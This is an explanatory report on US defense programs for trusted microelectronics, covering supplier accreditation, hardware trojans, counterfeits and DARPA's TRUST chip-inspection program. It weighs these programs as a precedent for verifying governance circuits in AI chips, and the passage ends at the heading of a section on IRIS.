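# US defense programs for trusted microelectronics as a precedent for verifying what AI chips contain

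## How a chip can differ from its design, and why the Pentagon began to check

Trusted microelectronics are chips that a buyer can be confident will work as expected and have not been tampered with. The US Department of Defense (DoD, called the Department of War in recent official documents) has run programs to obtain such chips since 2004. Outside companies make most of the chips in its weapons, radios and satellites, often abroad. To check their work, DoD has tried accrediting suppliers, examining finished chips, developing tags for genuine parts and collecting evidence about chips from commercial factories.

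This experience may matter outside defense. A government that wanted some control over advanced AI chips could require each one to contain a governance feature, a circuit that might report the chip's location or limit unauthorized use. A simple location-reporting circuit would hold a secret key and use it to answer queries from a server at a known place. No signal travels faster than light, so a correct reply within a thousandth of a second would show that the key is within about 150 kilometres of the server. Whoever enforced such a rule would need to know that the chips leaving the factory contain the circuit. Could the methods that DoD developed for its own chips show this?

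### From design file to delivered chip

A chip begins as data. Engineers describe what it should do in a specialized language, and software turns the description into a list of logic gates and their connections, then into a layout, a drawing of every shape on every layer of the chip. Anyone who later checks the chip compares it with the approved version of this data, called the reference design. Design teams usually buy ready-made blocks from other firms and depend on other firms' software, so a circuit that nobody asked for can enter the design before it reaches a factory. *TPAD* (2015), a paper on preventing unwanted changes to chips, treats the design software as no more trustworthy than the factory.

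The layout goes to a mask maker, who turns it into photomasks, plates that each carry the pattern for one layer of the chip. An insider, or someone who intercepts the file, can alter the layout, and the masks will then reproduce the alteration on every chip. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (2026) lists the transfer of design files and the handling of masks and wafers among the points where a design company has to trust others.

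The foundry, a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs, then uses the masks to print patterns onto silicon wafers and builds up transistors and wiring by depositing and etching material in layers. A dishonest foundry could add, delete or change cells, the small standard circuits from which designers assemble a layout. *EVHA* (2022), a paper on inspecting chips by image, aims to detect these changes. The foundry could also keep every circuit in place but alter the manufacturing process. According to *Hardware Trojan Detection Using Unsupervised Deep Learning* (2022), an attacker willing to pay for a separate mask could alter only a small share of the chips and would probably get them past standard tests. The same paper considers changes made in the factory much harder to find than changes made during design, which careful analysis of the design data can reveal.

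A packaging company cuts the wafers into individual chips and seals each one in a case with external contacts. Someone could put a different chip in the case at this point, and the case would hide it. A test house then runs each part, sorts the parts by performance and throws out the failures, but someone could sell the failed parts for profit instead. The parts may then pass through several distributors before they reach the company that builds them into equipment, and any distributor can change a label.

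The Defense Science Board, a committee that gives the Secretary of Defense independent advice, examined this chain for custom chips in *High Performance Microchip Supply* (2005). It rated design and mask making as very high risk because the people who do that work have direct access to the design data, and it gave delivery the same rating. It also saw opportunities at the foundry for unauthorized process changes and substitution. The Board noted that an attacker who gains access during design can affect every unit, while one who gains access late can choose a target. As an example of late access, it described how Soviet agents in the early 1980s intercepted typewriters bound for the US embassy in Moscow and modified them to obtain a copy of every document the staff typed.

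### Four questions about one chip

DoD uses the word "trust" for several properties. The Board's definition includes that chips perform as expected and are free from compromise, and its account of trustworthiness adds that nobody has stolen secrets from the design. It helps to consider these properties separately when judging evidence.

*Provenance* is where a chip came from and who handled it. *Integrity* means that its circuits match the reference design, with nothing added, removed or altered. A chip *works as specified* if it does what it should, at the required speed and for the required number of years. The *design itself* may also be flawed, in which case every chip that matches it will have the same flaw.

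For the location circuit, shipping records that trace the chip to a known foundry establish provenance but provide no direct evidence about the circuit. A match between the chip and its layout establishes integrity. A correct reply to a test query shows that the circuit works, at least on that day. A chip could pass all three checks even if the approved design had a weakness that let an owner copy the secret key to another machine and answer the queries from a different country.

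A chip can pass one of these checks and fail another. The Board warned that small shifts in the spacing of a chip's lines can drastically shorten its life. If a foundry narrowed the gap between some wires, the chip would still come from the right factory and pass a functional test on delivery. Measuring the wires and comparing them with the layout would reveal the change. Otherwise, the user would discover the problem only when the chip failed a few years later. The reverse case is common in the market for spare parts, where sellers pass off used chips from scrapped circuit boards as new. These chips have exactly the circuits they should have, even though their history is false.

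These two cases correspond roughly to the two threats that appear most often in defense documents. A *hardware trojan* is a deliberate, hidden malicious change to a chip's circuits; Gudger (2015), in written testimony to a House committee, gave DoD's definition as "a malicious modification to an integrated circuit." A *counterfeit* is a recycled, relabelled, cloned or rejected part sold as a genuine new one. A counterfeiter only needs the part to sell, while the maker of a trojan needs it to keep working normally until the trojan takes effect. *Digital Twin for Secure Semiconductor Lifecycle Management* (2022) calls counterfeits the most frequent hazard of an untrustworthy supply chain. A good record of provenance is a strong defense against counterfeits but a weaker one against trojans, because a trojan may have been inserted at the genuine factory.

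The Department of Defense's *DoD Assured Microelectronics Policy* (2014) lists malicious insertion, counterfeit parts, and the loss of technical information as threats. A spy in a foundry can copy a secret design without altering any chips, and part of DoD's spending on cleared staff and guarded premises protects against such theft. A civilian rule on AI chips might have little use for that protection.

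### Why a buyer cannot find out by running the chip

Test engineers write their tests from the specification. They apply inputs, compare the outputs with the expected ones and look for manufacturing defects. This works well for finding a chip that fails to do something it should, but poorly for finding extra functions, because engineers don't write tests for functions they don't know about.

A trojan typically has a trigger, which waits for some rare condition, and a payload, which does the harm once the condition arrives. Until then the chip behaves like any other, and it can pass a normal functional test, as *Hardware Trojan Attacks on Neural Networks* (2018) explains. Trying every input is no way out. Suppose the trigger waits for one particular 64-bit number. A tester who tried a billion numbers a second would need about 585 years to get through them all, and a trigger that waited for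 a sequence of numbers would take longer still. (A missing circuit is a different problem, since the tester at least knows what to ask of it.)

The Board stated flatly that neither extensive electrical testing nor reverse engineering could reliably detect a compromised chip, and that trust cannot be added to a chip after manufacture. Its only cited source for this was a June 2004 briefing by Randy Goodall of SEMATECH, the US industry's research consortium. Goodall thought it unlikely that anyone could verify foreign-made chips without destroying them. He said that testing by electrical signals was probably a problem with no known efficient general solution. He allowed that shortcuts might exist, but asked what would count as good enough in advanced warfare. Imaging, he said, would have to resolve individual transistors and layers through the package and anything else on top of them, and removing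 the package would help only a little. He also asked how much extra cost DoD would accept, and suggested comparing it with the cost of building or upgrading a small factory.

This was expert judgement, presented on one slide, and the Board reported no trials to support it. DARPA, DoD's research agency, later funded work on chip imaging that tested parts of it. The judgement supplied a technical argument for controlling how DoD's most critical chips were made, but DoD had already decided to do that before Goodall gave his briefing.

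### How the concern arose

For a long time DoD had little reason to ask such questions, because enough American companies made advanced chips and it was an important customer. In the 1970s defense accounted for 7% of the integrated circuit market. By 2005, on the Board's figures, the share was 1 to 2%, or perhaps $3.6 billion of $214 billion in worldwide sales. That was too little for DoD to tell the industry how to run its factories. Custom chips, the kind most exposed to tampering, made up roughly $300–400 million of the defense total, an estimate the Board called very crude and probably too high.

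Chip factories were also moving abroad. A leading-edge plant cost close to $3 billion, and many American chip companies had stopped building them, relying instead on foundries that could spread the expense over many customers. Taiwan had about two-thirds of the world's foundry capacity. The Board expected 59 plants worldwide to be using the newest wafer size by the end of 2005, 16 of them in the United States. Most of those 16 made only one type of memory or processor, and the Board thought that one could certainly make trusted chips for DoD, and at most three could. Almost all packaging and most testing had moved abroad.

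DoD's fallback had been government-owned facilities. The National Security Agency (NSA) opened a chip plant in 1990, which National Semiconductor ran (Blessing, 2025, *A Recent History of US Semiconductor Policy, 1980-2025*). Chip technology advanced faster than the plant did, and by 2005 the Board considered it inadequate and prohibitively expensive to keep near the state of the art.

In June 2003, Senator Joseph Lieberman put a white paper into the Congressional Record, *National Security Aspects of the Global Migration of the U.S. Semiconductor Industry* (2003). It blamed East Asian subsidies for much of the migration and reported a view within the intelligence community that relying on chips made in places such as China, Taiwan and Singapore was unacceptable. Lieberman asked DoD and two intelligence agencies for plans. On 10 October 2003, Deputy Secretary of Defense Paul Wolfowitz issued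 a memo calling for a Defense Trusted Integrated Circuits Strategy. The memo's five goals were to identify facilities, identify products, find near-term solutions, start research and keep the commercial chip industry healthy. According to a description of the *Trusted IC Supplier Accreditation Program*, guidance issued in January 2004 began work on a policy under which DoD's most critical systems would use only trusted foundries for their custom chips. DoD contracted with IBM for such a foundry the same year.

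In its February 2005 report, the Board called the opportunities for adversaries to manipulate American military chips "enormous and increasing". It approved of the foundry contract as a start but warned that DoD had no overall vision of what chips it would need or how to get them. It wrote that the strategy had to be to manage risk, since avoiding risk altogether would be too expensive even if it were possible. Thomas Hartwick, a member who dissented in part, agreed about chip security and the trusted foundry but objected to DoD taking on the reform of a profitable industry.

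The Board's proposed contract clause covered custom digital chips and exempted commercial parts that DoD orders by standard part number. The Board saw less risk in commercial parts as long as their makers could not tell which ones would end up in weapons, though it did not think them fully safe. Most AI chips are commercial parts of this sort, but anonymity would not reduce the risk under a rule that applied to all of them, because makers would know that every chip was covered.

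DoD's position in the market did not recover. GAO's *Trusted Defense Microelectronics* (2015), testimony from the audit office of Congress, found that DoD still had very little influence over commercial chipmakers and faulted it for putting off the alternatives that the Board had urged. According to the National Academies' *Strategies to Enable Assured Access to Semiconductors for the Department of Defense* (2024), the US share of world chip-making capacity fell from 16% in 2007 to 10% in 2022, when its share of leading-edge capacity was zero. The report concluded that as long as foreign companies lead, DoD can have a trusted chip or a most advanced one, but not one that is both. The chips that an AI rule would target are among the most advanced.

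## Accrediting the people and factories that make a chip

DoD's first method was to control who makes a chip. If cleared staff in guarded premises draw the layout, make the masks, process the wafers and seal the packages, and records account for the parts at every step, a buyer can reasonably infer that nobody tampered with them. This inference is based on evidence about the companies and their employees rather than the chip itself.

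The Defense Microelectronics Activity (DMEA), the DoD body that accredits suppliers, defines trust on its *Trusted Supplier Program* web page as confidence that comes from assessing "the integrity of the people and processes" that design, manufacture and distribute critical components. DMEA expects the integrity of the chip to follow from the integrity of the workforce and its procedures. A trusted source must keep a chain of custody for its chips, prevent deliberate or accidental changes to them, protect them from reverse engineering, and pose no reasonable threat of a break in supply.

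A laboratory can open a chip and compare its circuits with the layout. This shows what is in that chip, whoever made it, but reveals much less about the next one. Accreditation covers every chip that goes through the approved process, including those that nobody examines, but it gives no direct knowledge of any of them. It also helps keep designs secret, which examination can't do.

### How a company becomes accredited

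A company applies for accreditation to provide particular services at a particular site. DMEA accredits eight services: design, aggregation (combining several customers' designs on one wafer), brokerage, mask making, foundry work, post-processing, packaging and testing. The October 2016 supplier list for the Trusted Foundry Program, DoD's name for the whole effort, included DPA Components International in California for packaging and testing only, and a General Dynamics site in Arizona for design and brokerage only. Sandia National Laboratories described an even narrower accreditation, covering a single foundry process that makes radiation-hardened custom chips.

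The company therefore starts by deciding how much of its business to submit for assessment. In NCMS's *Optimization of Microelectronics for Improved Maintenance and Sustainment*, a project to prepare one foundry for eventual trusted status, the first task is to decide which departments, staff and processes an assessment would cover. The second is to find the least intrusive security arrangements that would meet the required level. Companies pay for their own security infrastructure and staff, according to the Department of Defense's *Assured Microelectronics Policy* (2014), a report to Congress.

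The next step is a facility clearance, which is a finding that a company may have access to classified information. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) issues the clearance and monitors whether the company remains eligible, according to its *Entity Vetting, Facility Clearances & FOCI*. The process begins with a sponsor. DMEA can sponsor a company through a cooperative research agreement, and DCSA then clears the site and its people at DMEA's request. The company's key managers must submit their own clearance applications by day 45, according to Kitzman (2025), a DCSA briefing on the process.

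Foreign ownership can block a company's application. The company must declare its foreign interests on a standard form. Under the rules in *Companies in Mitigation Process*, it is ineligible if there is a reasonable basis to conclude that foreign dominance over its management may harm its classified work. According to *Trusted Access to Microelectronics* (Glum, 2024), an article from the Potomac Institute, a Washington think tank, the accreditation model was stricter and allowed only companies fully owned and operating in the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia or New Zealand.

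A clearance is a judgement about whether a company and its staff can keep secrets. DMEA also relies on it as evidence that they won't tamper with chips, which is a reasonable extension but still an extension. The rest of the assessment bears more directly on the product. Chesebrough (2024), in *Building Mission Assurance with Trusted Suppliers*, slides that promote the accredited companies, lists what accreditation covers besides clearances:

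- quality and configuration management, which includes recording each version of a design and who approved each change
- a chain-of-custody plan, with procedures and paperwork for each handover
- controls on the manufacturing process
- internal and external audits

An accredited company receives a certificate. One such certificate, DMEA's *Microelectronics Trusted Source* (2018), accredits BAE Systems Electronic Systems in Category 1A for design, aggregation, brokerage, packaging and testing. It took effect on 27 January 2018 and came up for renewal two years later. Category 1A corresponds to a DoD grade for its most critical systems, and Sandia describes it as requiring the most stringent protection. A Category 2 plant has measures to protect the integrity of chips but lacks full trusted foundry status, the trade publication Semiconductor Engineering reported in 2018. DMEA's web page does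 not define the categories.

Department of Defense Instruction 5200.44, *Protection of Mission Critical Functions to Achieve Trusted Systems and Networks* (2024), requires DMEA to review every accreditation once a year but sets out no grounds or procedure for withdrawing one. Presumably a supplier can lose its accreditation by failing a review or letting the certificate lapse. It could also lose its facility clearance if it came under new foreign ownership.

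None of these documents describes an assessor comparing a finished chip with its design. DMEA's detailed criteria may go further than its public descriptions, but other evidence also suggests that accreditation does not include this comparison. The 2014 report to Congress treats product inspection as a separate countermeasure from the use of accredited suppliers. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the Department of Defense's Transition From a Trusted Foundry Model* (2022) reports that an internal DoD document from 2020 described DMEA's framework as relying heavily on "facility-centric evaluation criteria". Accredited test houses do run the chips, but an ordinary functional test does not compare a chip with its layout.

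Another DoD scheme, the Qualified Manufacturers List, does test products as part of approving a factory. To join, a company has to show that its materials and processes work, using samples from production or special test chips that represent the worst case. These tests check quality and reliability. DoD told Congress in 2014 that adopting its military test specifications was unlikely to let a program detect or prevent malicious changes.

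### When a program must use an accredited supplier

DoD Instruction 5200.44 requires application-specific integrated circuits (ASICs) in certain systems to come "from a trusted supplier using trusted processes accredited by" DMEA. ASICs are chips that are custom-designed and custom-made, or tailored to a specific military use. The requirement applies to systems that handle national security functions, systems for which a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability would have a high impact, and any others that a DoD organization designates as critical to a military or intelligence mission. It covers services as well as products, including packaging and testing.

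If no trusted supplier is available, the head of the relevant Department of Defense component, such as a military department or defense agency, can approve a purchase from another supplier. The department's instruction requires the component head to first consider a list of risk-management practices, including intelligence on the supplier, known vulnerabilities, possible safeguards, and testing. It does not name any examination that a chip from an unaccredited supplier must pass. Glum writes that the Office of the Secretary of Defense can issue waivers, but he cites the instruction's 2012 edition, and the current text gives the decision to the component head.

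The instruction binds DoD organizations but not their contractors, as Chesebrough (2023) points out in an earlier set of slides, so a program office has to write the requirement into each contract. An accredited company does not necessarily provide its trusted service by default, so DoD advised programs in 2014 to specify a trusted process in the contract. Without that requirement, a chip from an accredited factory may have gone through the factory's ordinary commercial process. Some older weapons already contained custom chips from unaccredited sources when the rule was introduced. Remaking these chips could cost too much or take too long, especially if the program had bought a lifetime supply, so the program had to find other safeguards.

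Field-programmable gate arrays, or FPGAs, are a hard case for the rule. They are standard chips that the customer configures after manufacture, and many defense programs use them as a cheaper alternative to ASICs. Semiconductor Engineering reported in 2018 that factories in Taiwan made a large percentage of defense FPGAs. David Gamba of Xilinx, which makes FPGAs, told the publication that the factory gets no information about the customer's design. That protects secrets and makes it harder to sabotage a particular weapon, but it provides no evidence about the circuits in the blank chip. In 2014, DoD advised having cleared people program the most critical FPGAs in cleared premises.

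A standard AI chip is a commercial part, so the rule would not cover it. Accreditation has never been a general condition for selling chips in the United States, or even for selling them to DoD.

### One chip through the chain

Suppose a contractor needs an ASIC to encrypt a military radio's messages. Every company that works on the chip is accredited. A design house draws up the layout, records the version that the customer approves and sends it to a mask maker. The mask maker's staff check that they have the right file, make the masks and log each one. The masks go to a foundry, which records the wafers it prints from them. A packaging company cuts up the wafers and accounts for every chip, including the broken ones. A test house tests the finished parts, destroys the rejects and ships the rest.

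The buyer then holds a set of records in which each company vouches for one step. They support the claim that these parts came from those wafers, which came from those masks, which came from the approved file. The claim is only as good as the weakest step. Imagine that the buyer is 99% sure of each of the five steps, and that the risks are independent. The buyer can then be about 95% sure that nobody interfered with the chip. (These numbers are invented, and DMEA's certificates carry no such figures.)

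Now suppose the radio needs a type of package that no accredited company offers. The head of the component approves a commercial packaging plant abroad, and the finished parts come back to the accredited test house. The records for the design, masks and wafers are as good as before, but they no longer establish which chip is inside the package, because someone at the packaging plant could have swapped it. The test house would probably notice a chip that encrypted messages incorrectly, but not one that encrypted them correctly and also leaked the key under some rare condition. If the buyer is only 80% sure of the packaging plant, confidence in the whole chain falls to about 77%, and better security at the foundry could not raise it above 80%.

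The buyer could reduce this risk by opening a few of the returned parts and comparing them with chips kept back from the same wafers. The buyer would then be relying on inspection as well as accreditation.

### An insider at an accredited plant

The chain can also fail when every step stays with an accredited supplier. For example, an engineer at the mask maker who has held a clearance for ten years, but recently began working for a foreign intelligence service, could add a small trojan to the layout file just before the masks are made. The plant would then print it onto every wafer.

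Suppose an engineer passes an accurate background check and later adds extra shapes to a chip's layout file. The controls on design data offer the best chance of catching her. A colleague who compares the file she used with the one the customer approved should find the extra shapes. The comparison takes skill, because engineers routinely adjust a layout's shapes so that they print properly, and it fails if she can alter the file afterwards or signs it off herself. Inspecting the masks won't help if the inspector compares them with her altered file.

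After that, the records and tests show nothing wrong. The masks move between accredited companies with genuine signatures. The chips pass their functional tests because the trojan stays dormant. Annual reviewers find that the company has cleared staff and proper procedures. The only false part of the chip's records is the assumption that the people involved were loyal.

Accreditation still makes such an attack less likely. It limits the number of people with access, screens them, and leaves a record that would help investigators narrow down the suspects. But it can't show a buyer whether an attack has happened. That would require examining the masks or the chips. The 2014 report describes stripping a chip layer by layer and photographing it, and says the most advanced versions of such techniques are useful for finding malicious circuits.

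### How DoD lost access to leading-edge manufacture

The scheme began with one company, IBM. In 2004 the Trusted Access Program Office, then part of the National Security Agency, arranged for IBM to make chips for DoD and the intelligence agencies. Glum describes two contracts, one for access to IBM's plant and for wafers that combined several customers' designs, and the other for security. The security contract was necessary because IBM's plants in Essex Junction, Vermont, and East Fishkill, New York, also made commercial chips. In general, according to Semiconductor Engineering, executives and workers in the program underwent background checks, and plants kept certain parts of the defense work separate.

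Around 2007 DMEA began accrediting other companies, so that a chip could stay with trusted suppliers from design to testing. Accreditation gave these companies the right to compete for business but did not guarantee them any. Many joined, but GAO found that, as of August 2014, IBM was still the only accredited supplier of the leading-edge chips that DoD needed.

Two months later IBM announced that it would transfer its chip plants to GlobalFoundries, a US-based company owned by an Abu Dhabi investment fund. The business was losing money, so IBM paid GlobalFoundries to take it, and the transfer closed in July 2015. The US government committee that reviews foreign investments required a separate American company, GlobalFoundries US, to carry out the defense contracts under a board of approved US citizens. Although the sale itself changed no machine or chip on the production line, DoD had to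 re-establish its basis for trusting what the plants made.

The old IBM plants were also falling behind. Chip makers name each manufacturing generation after a length in nanometres, with smaller numbers for newer generations. The most advanced standard process in these plants was 32 nanometres. DMEA extended its agreement to cover 14-nanometre chips from a newer GlobalFoundries plant in New York State, which at first had only Category 2 status. In August 2018, GlobalFoundries stopped developing its 7-nanometre process because research costs were rising and only a few customers needed such advanced chips. That left only Intel, Samsung and Taiwan's TSMC at or near the leading edge, and none of them had an accredited plant for leading-edge chips.

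GlobalFoundries' newer plant, in Malta, New York, later achieved Category 1A, the top grade, according to *Semiconductors for DoD platforms approved for manufacturing* (Taylor, May 2023). The company credited its security processes, equipment and oversight, Semiconductor Digest reported. A large modern plant could evidently meet DMEA's requirements, but Malta was no longer at the leading edge. In 2024, Glum put the state of the art at 7 nanometres and below, and the limit of accredited manufacturing at 12.

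### Why the leading-edge plants stayed outside

DoD officials came to see the program's rules as a cause of this. In May 2020 the department's director of research and engineering for modernization told an industry meeting that the trusted foundry model had failed. Officials from the same part of DoD later told the DoD Office of Inspector General why a modern plant that followed the rules could not succeed commercially.

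One reason was the workforce, because running such a plant takes engineering skills so specialized that a company must hire from all over the world to find them. The accreditation rules depend on clearances, and export controls add to the difficulty because DoD's custom designs often count as military technical data. A company needs a license for each foreign national to whom it releases that data. The other reason was commercial pressure, which the officials said was confining the available trusted foundries to increasingly obsolete technology. They added that the policy did not account for newer chips that customers can program after manufacture, which lets them keep the sensitive part of a design away from the factory.

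This evidence comes from officials who were developing a replacement for the policy, and the Inspector General did not test it independently. Neither Glum nor Semiconductor Engineering attributes GlobalFoundries' decision in 2018 to security rules, and the company would have faced the same research costs without them. The rules better explain why no other company took its place. TSMC's plants in Taiwan were ineligible because of their location. Large foundries also had little to gain, because military orders were still such a small share of demand. Michael Fritze of the Potomac Institute told Semiconductor Engineering that many chip companies regarded government business as "an annoyance".

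A government that regulates AI chips might have more leverage than DoD had as a customer, because it could withhold permission to sell the whole product. But AI chips come from the kind of plant the officials were describing. If a rule relied on current accreditation, either the plants would have to replace much of their workforce or the government would have to accept engineers it had not cleared.

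### The case for accreditation

Glum makes the fullest defense of the scheme. He argues that accreditation establishes trust before manufacture begins, so nobody has to review each part afterwards. Such reviews, he says, could delay a weapons program by years. He adds that in more than 15 years, no known malicious part has come from an accredited supplier.

The argument about time is persuasive, at least for a program that needs many different chips in small numbers. The record is harder to interpret, because we would expect the same record if accreditation worked, if few people tried to plant trojans, or if they succeeded and nobody looked. The scheme's failures are unlikely to come to light if nobody has to compare chips with their designs. Glum gives no comparable figure for unaccredited suppliers.

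Chesebrough makes a broader argument for the accredited companies, saying that a single commercial component can pass through so many suppliers that securing it is difficult or impossible, and that tests for defective and counterfeit parts are inadequate. Accreditation at least identifies who handled the chip and holds them to known criteria. It also gives DoD something no laboratory examination could, a steady supply of chips in small quantities, often long after commercial manufacturers have stopped making them.

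Some of the officials' colleagues disagreed that accreditation was finished. In comments on the DoD Inspector General's report, the modernization office wrote that DoD did not intend its new approach to replace accreditation, and that using an accredited supplier would count as one safeguard among several. A Deputy Under Secretary complained that the report had mischaracterized the effectiveness of the trusted foundry model. The Inspector General's office replied that it had not assessed the effectiveness of either approach, and that DoD's own documents had described phasing out the old one.

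Glum proposes adapting accreditation to leading-edge plants through several tiers of trust, agreements with more allied countries, and a requirement that new American factories with federal subsidies seek accreditation. He would also make operators of critical infrastructure buy trusted chips, which would create a larger market for them. He argues that modern plants are so heavily automated that a "light touch" could secure defense work inside a commercial factory. He says that suitable procedures already exist but does not describe them or report a trial. The Department of Defense's later *DoDI 5200.50* (2025) keeps accredited suppliers as one option "where appropriate", alongside long-term access contracts and assurance based on evidence about the chips.

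## Examining the finished chip: DARPA's TRUST and IRIS programs

A buyer who does not want to rely on a chip's makers can examine the chip itself. This means recovering enough of the chip's structure or behavior to compare it with a reference. The reference is usually the approved layout, but it can also be a written specification or another chip the buyer already trusts.

*Metrics for TRUST in Integrated Circuits* (Wilt, Meitzler and DeVale, 2008) argues for examining chips, and its argument also counts against relying on accreditation. It points out that an adversary with access to a design may choose not to tamper with it if the consequences of being caught would be too severe. A supplier's clean record therefore does not establish trust, and the buyer needs new data, measured by trusted people, on every design that passes through untrusted hands. Wilt, Meitzler and DeVale worked at Johns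 Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory, which was helping DARPA measure how well examination could work.

### Taking a chip apart

Suppose a laboratory has a chip from an untrusted foundry and a copy of the layout sent to the foundry. Technicians first take the chip out of its package. They then remove its layers one at a time, by polishing or etching, and photograph each newly exposed layer. They usually use a scanning electron microscope, which sweeps a beam of electrons across the surface and forms an image from the electrons that come off it. Each sharp image covers only a tiny part of the chip, so each layer needs a great many. Software joins these into a single picture and aligns it with the pictures of the layers above and below.

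The laboratory next reconstructs the circuit. Pictures of the upper layers show the metal wires and the small plugs that connect one layer of wires to the next. The lowest layers contain the transistors and the contacts that join them to the wiring. Software identifies these parts and produces a netlist, which lists the components and how they connect. The laboratory can compare this with a netlist taken from the approved layout, or skip the netlist and compare the shapes in the pictures directly with those in the layout. The system in *EVHA* compares cell by cell and looks for ordinary manufacturing defects as well as trojans.

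A good chip will not match its layout exactly. Foundries add scraps of unconnected metal and cut holes in wide wires to help the polishing machines leave an even surface. Wilt and colleagues note that the comparison has to ignore such changes and still pick out the unexpected ones. An examiner therefore has to know which changes a particular foundry normally makes, and the foundry is often the best source of that information.

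The finest layers of a chip are the most expensive to image. According to *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST* (2015), a good image of the contact layer costs 16 times as much as one of a metal layer because it needs higher magnification. Four times the magnification would account for this, since covering the same area would then take 16 times as many images. The paper concludes that laboratories can examine only a small number of chips this way.

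In that paper, the examiner compares the pictures with pictures of a "golden chip", one already known to be good. Someone must first establish that the golden chip is good, though, and it may have come from the same foundry. Comparing the examined chip with its layout avoids this problem if the layout itself is sound.

### Looking without destroying

Destructive imaging can give detailed evidence about a chip but leaves it unusable. Non-destructive methods generally reveal less, but they leave the chip working, so a laboratory can in principle apply them to every chip it buys.

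Some of these methods produce images. X-rays pass through a chip and can show its wiring in three dimensions. Infrared light passes through silicon and can reach the transistors from behind. Other methods measure side effects of the chip's operation, such as its power consumption or the time its signals take, and compare the results with those from a golden chip. Good chips also vary, so a small alteration can be hard to tell from normal variation.

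*Hardware Trojan Detection Using Unsupervised Deep Learning* examines another side effect, the magnetic field that currents produce inside a working chip. The researchers mapped the field with a diamond sensor and trained software to pick out unusual maps. To save time, they configured trojans into programmable chips (FPGAs). The experiment therefore tested whether the method can distinguish circuits that behave differently, but it included no chip altered by a foundry.

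A designer can also build monitoring circuits into the chip, such as small oscillators whose frequency should shift if someone changes the layout around them. *Two Countermeasures* points out that a dishonest foundry can change these circuits too.

Ordinary electrical tests also leave the chip intact, but they are far better at detecting accidental design flaws than deliberately hidden changes (Brookings, 2016).

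### The TRUST program

DARPA set up its Trust in Integrated Circuits program, known as TRUST, to find out how much examining a chip could reveal. It asked for proposals in early 2007 and awarded the first contracts that October, according to Defense Industry Daily's *Secure Semiconductors*. The Defense Science Board had concluded in 2005 that nobody could rely on reverse engineering to find a compromised chip. *DARPA “TRUST in IC’s” Effort* (Collins, 2007), a set of slides by the DARPA official who presented the program, repeats that conclusion and then lists cheaper and faster reverse engineering among the problems to solve.

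The TRUST program covered three situations. In the first, the buyer trusts the design but not the foundry, and wants to know whether the delivered chip does what it should "and nothing more". In the second, the buyer doubts the design software or the ready-made blocks in the design. The third concerns the data that configures FPGAs. DARPA's *Trust in Integrated Circuits* (2008) describes the work on foundries as a combination of destructive and non-destructive reverse engineering. Contractors were allowed to take apart only one device. The chips had features of 90 nanometres or less and nine or more layers. One technique under study combined two of the slowest steps by etching the chip with a focused ion beam while an electron microscope imaged it.

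DARPA assigned different teams to alter the chips and to find the alterations. MIT Lincoln Laboratory led the red team, which plays the attacker in a security exercise. The University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute (ISI) produced the test chips and test software, so that every contractor worked on the same material. The Johns Hopkins laboratory handled the scoring. Contractors led by Raytheon, a defense company, did most of the searching. *The Hunt for the Kill Switch* (Adee, 2008), an article in the magazine IEEE Spectrum, reported that in January 2008 DARPA sent three contractors four identical copies of a chip containing malicious circuits and gave them a few months to find as many of the circuits as they could.

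This arrangement made the test much more credible than one in which contractors graded themselves. But ISI also belonged to the team that tried X-ray analysis, and DARPA's paper does not explain how the institute kept the two jobs apart. Even with complete separation, such a test measures only how well contractors find the kinds of alteration that the red team thought of.

#### How DARPA kept score

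DARPA's TRUST program aimed to detect any change to a chip, not only trojans, so examiners didn't have to judge what a change was for. The agency's program page, *TRUST*, calls this a departure from the traditional approach. The program scored contractors on the probability that they would flag a changed transistor or wire and the probability that they would flag an unchanged one (a false alarm).

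Collins illustrated why both numbers matter with a chip of a million transistors. The chip includes an adder, a circuit that adds numbers, made of 2,048 transistors, two of which have been tampered with. One method inspects individual transistors. It finds one of the two and also flags four unaltered ones, so its detection rate is 50% and its false alarm rate is four in a million. Another method tests what the adder does and flags the whole adder as faulty. This catches both altered transistors, for a detection rate of 100%, but it also flags 2,046 good ones, or about two in every thousand on the chip.

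The second method's perfect score comes from a worked example, not a laboratory test. Collins presented the adder in March 2007, months before DARPA awarded the contracts, to show how to do the arithmetic, although *Exploration of Digital Circuits and Transistor-Level Testing in the DARPA TRUST Program* (Tatum, 2015), a master's thesis from the Air Force Institute of Technology, describes it as the program's first experiment.

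DARPA's public targets for the first year required a contractor to detect 90% of the changed elements in a chip from an untrusted foundry, with false alarms on no more than one unchanged element in a thousand. The chip would have 100,000 transistors, and the contractor could spend 480 hours of combined human and machine time on it. The targets for FPGA designs were the same. For ASIC designs, DARPA required only 80% detection. Its 2008 paper suggests that checking these designs was perhaps the hardest of the three tasks, because commercial design software checks that a chip has all the functions it should but generally does not look for extra ones.

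Wilt and colleagues calculated how much evidence would show that a contractor had met a target, since finding nine changes out of ten could be luck. To be 90% confident that the true detection rate was at least 90%, the scorers needed a test chip with at least 21 altered transistors. If there were only 21, the contractor had to find all of them, and if there were 1,000, it had to find 913. A contractor could wrongly flag up to 87 of 100,000 transistors and still pass. A method that gives a single verdict on a whole chip, such as one based on its overall electrical signature, would have to be tested on many chips, because each chip supplies only one data point.

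These targets apply to single transistors, but a buyer wants to know about the whole chip. If an alteration involved three transistors and each had an independent 90% chance of detection, the examiner would notice at least one 99.9% of the time. The chances may well not be independent, since one blurred image could hide all three. Collins listed the relationship between scores for single transistors and scores for whole chips among the program's open technical challenges.

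#### What the public record shows about results

TRUST had three one-year phases. In each new phase, DARPA raised the number of transistors and the required detection rate, and reduced the time and false alarms allowed. DARPA's public descriptions of the program do not give the contractors' scores.

DARPA called its targets "go/no-go" milestones, and Raytheon received contracts for the second phase in December 2008 and for the third in February 2010, Defense Industry Daily reports. That suggests Raytheon's earlier results were good enough for DARPA to continue, but it doesn't show which of the three tasks Raytheon did well on, or how well it did.

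Tatum looked for weaknesses in the approach several years later. He drew small circuits, such as an inverter, as both a schematic and a metal layout, extracted a netlist from each, and ran software to see whether the two matched. He found that the comparison overlooked parasitic capacitance, the unwanted storage of charge between neighboring wires, which can make a manufactured chip fail. It also did not effectively check for errors in wire dimensions, since a wire that is too long or too wide still connects the same two gates. He used computer drawings of a few gates and no manufactured chips, so he did not test how well contractors could image real silicon. But his experiments do show that a matching netlist can establish that a chip has the right circuits but not that it will work as specified.

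### IRIS and chips without a layout

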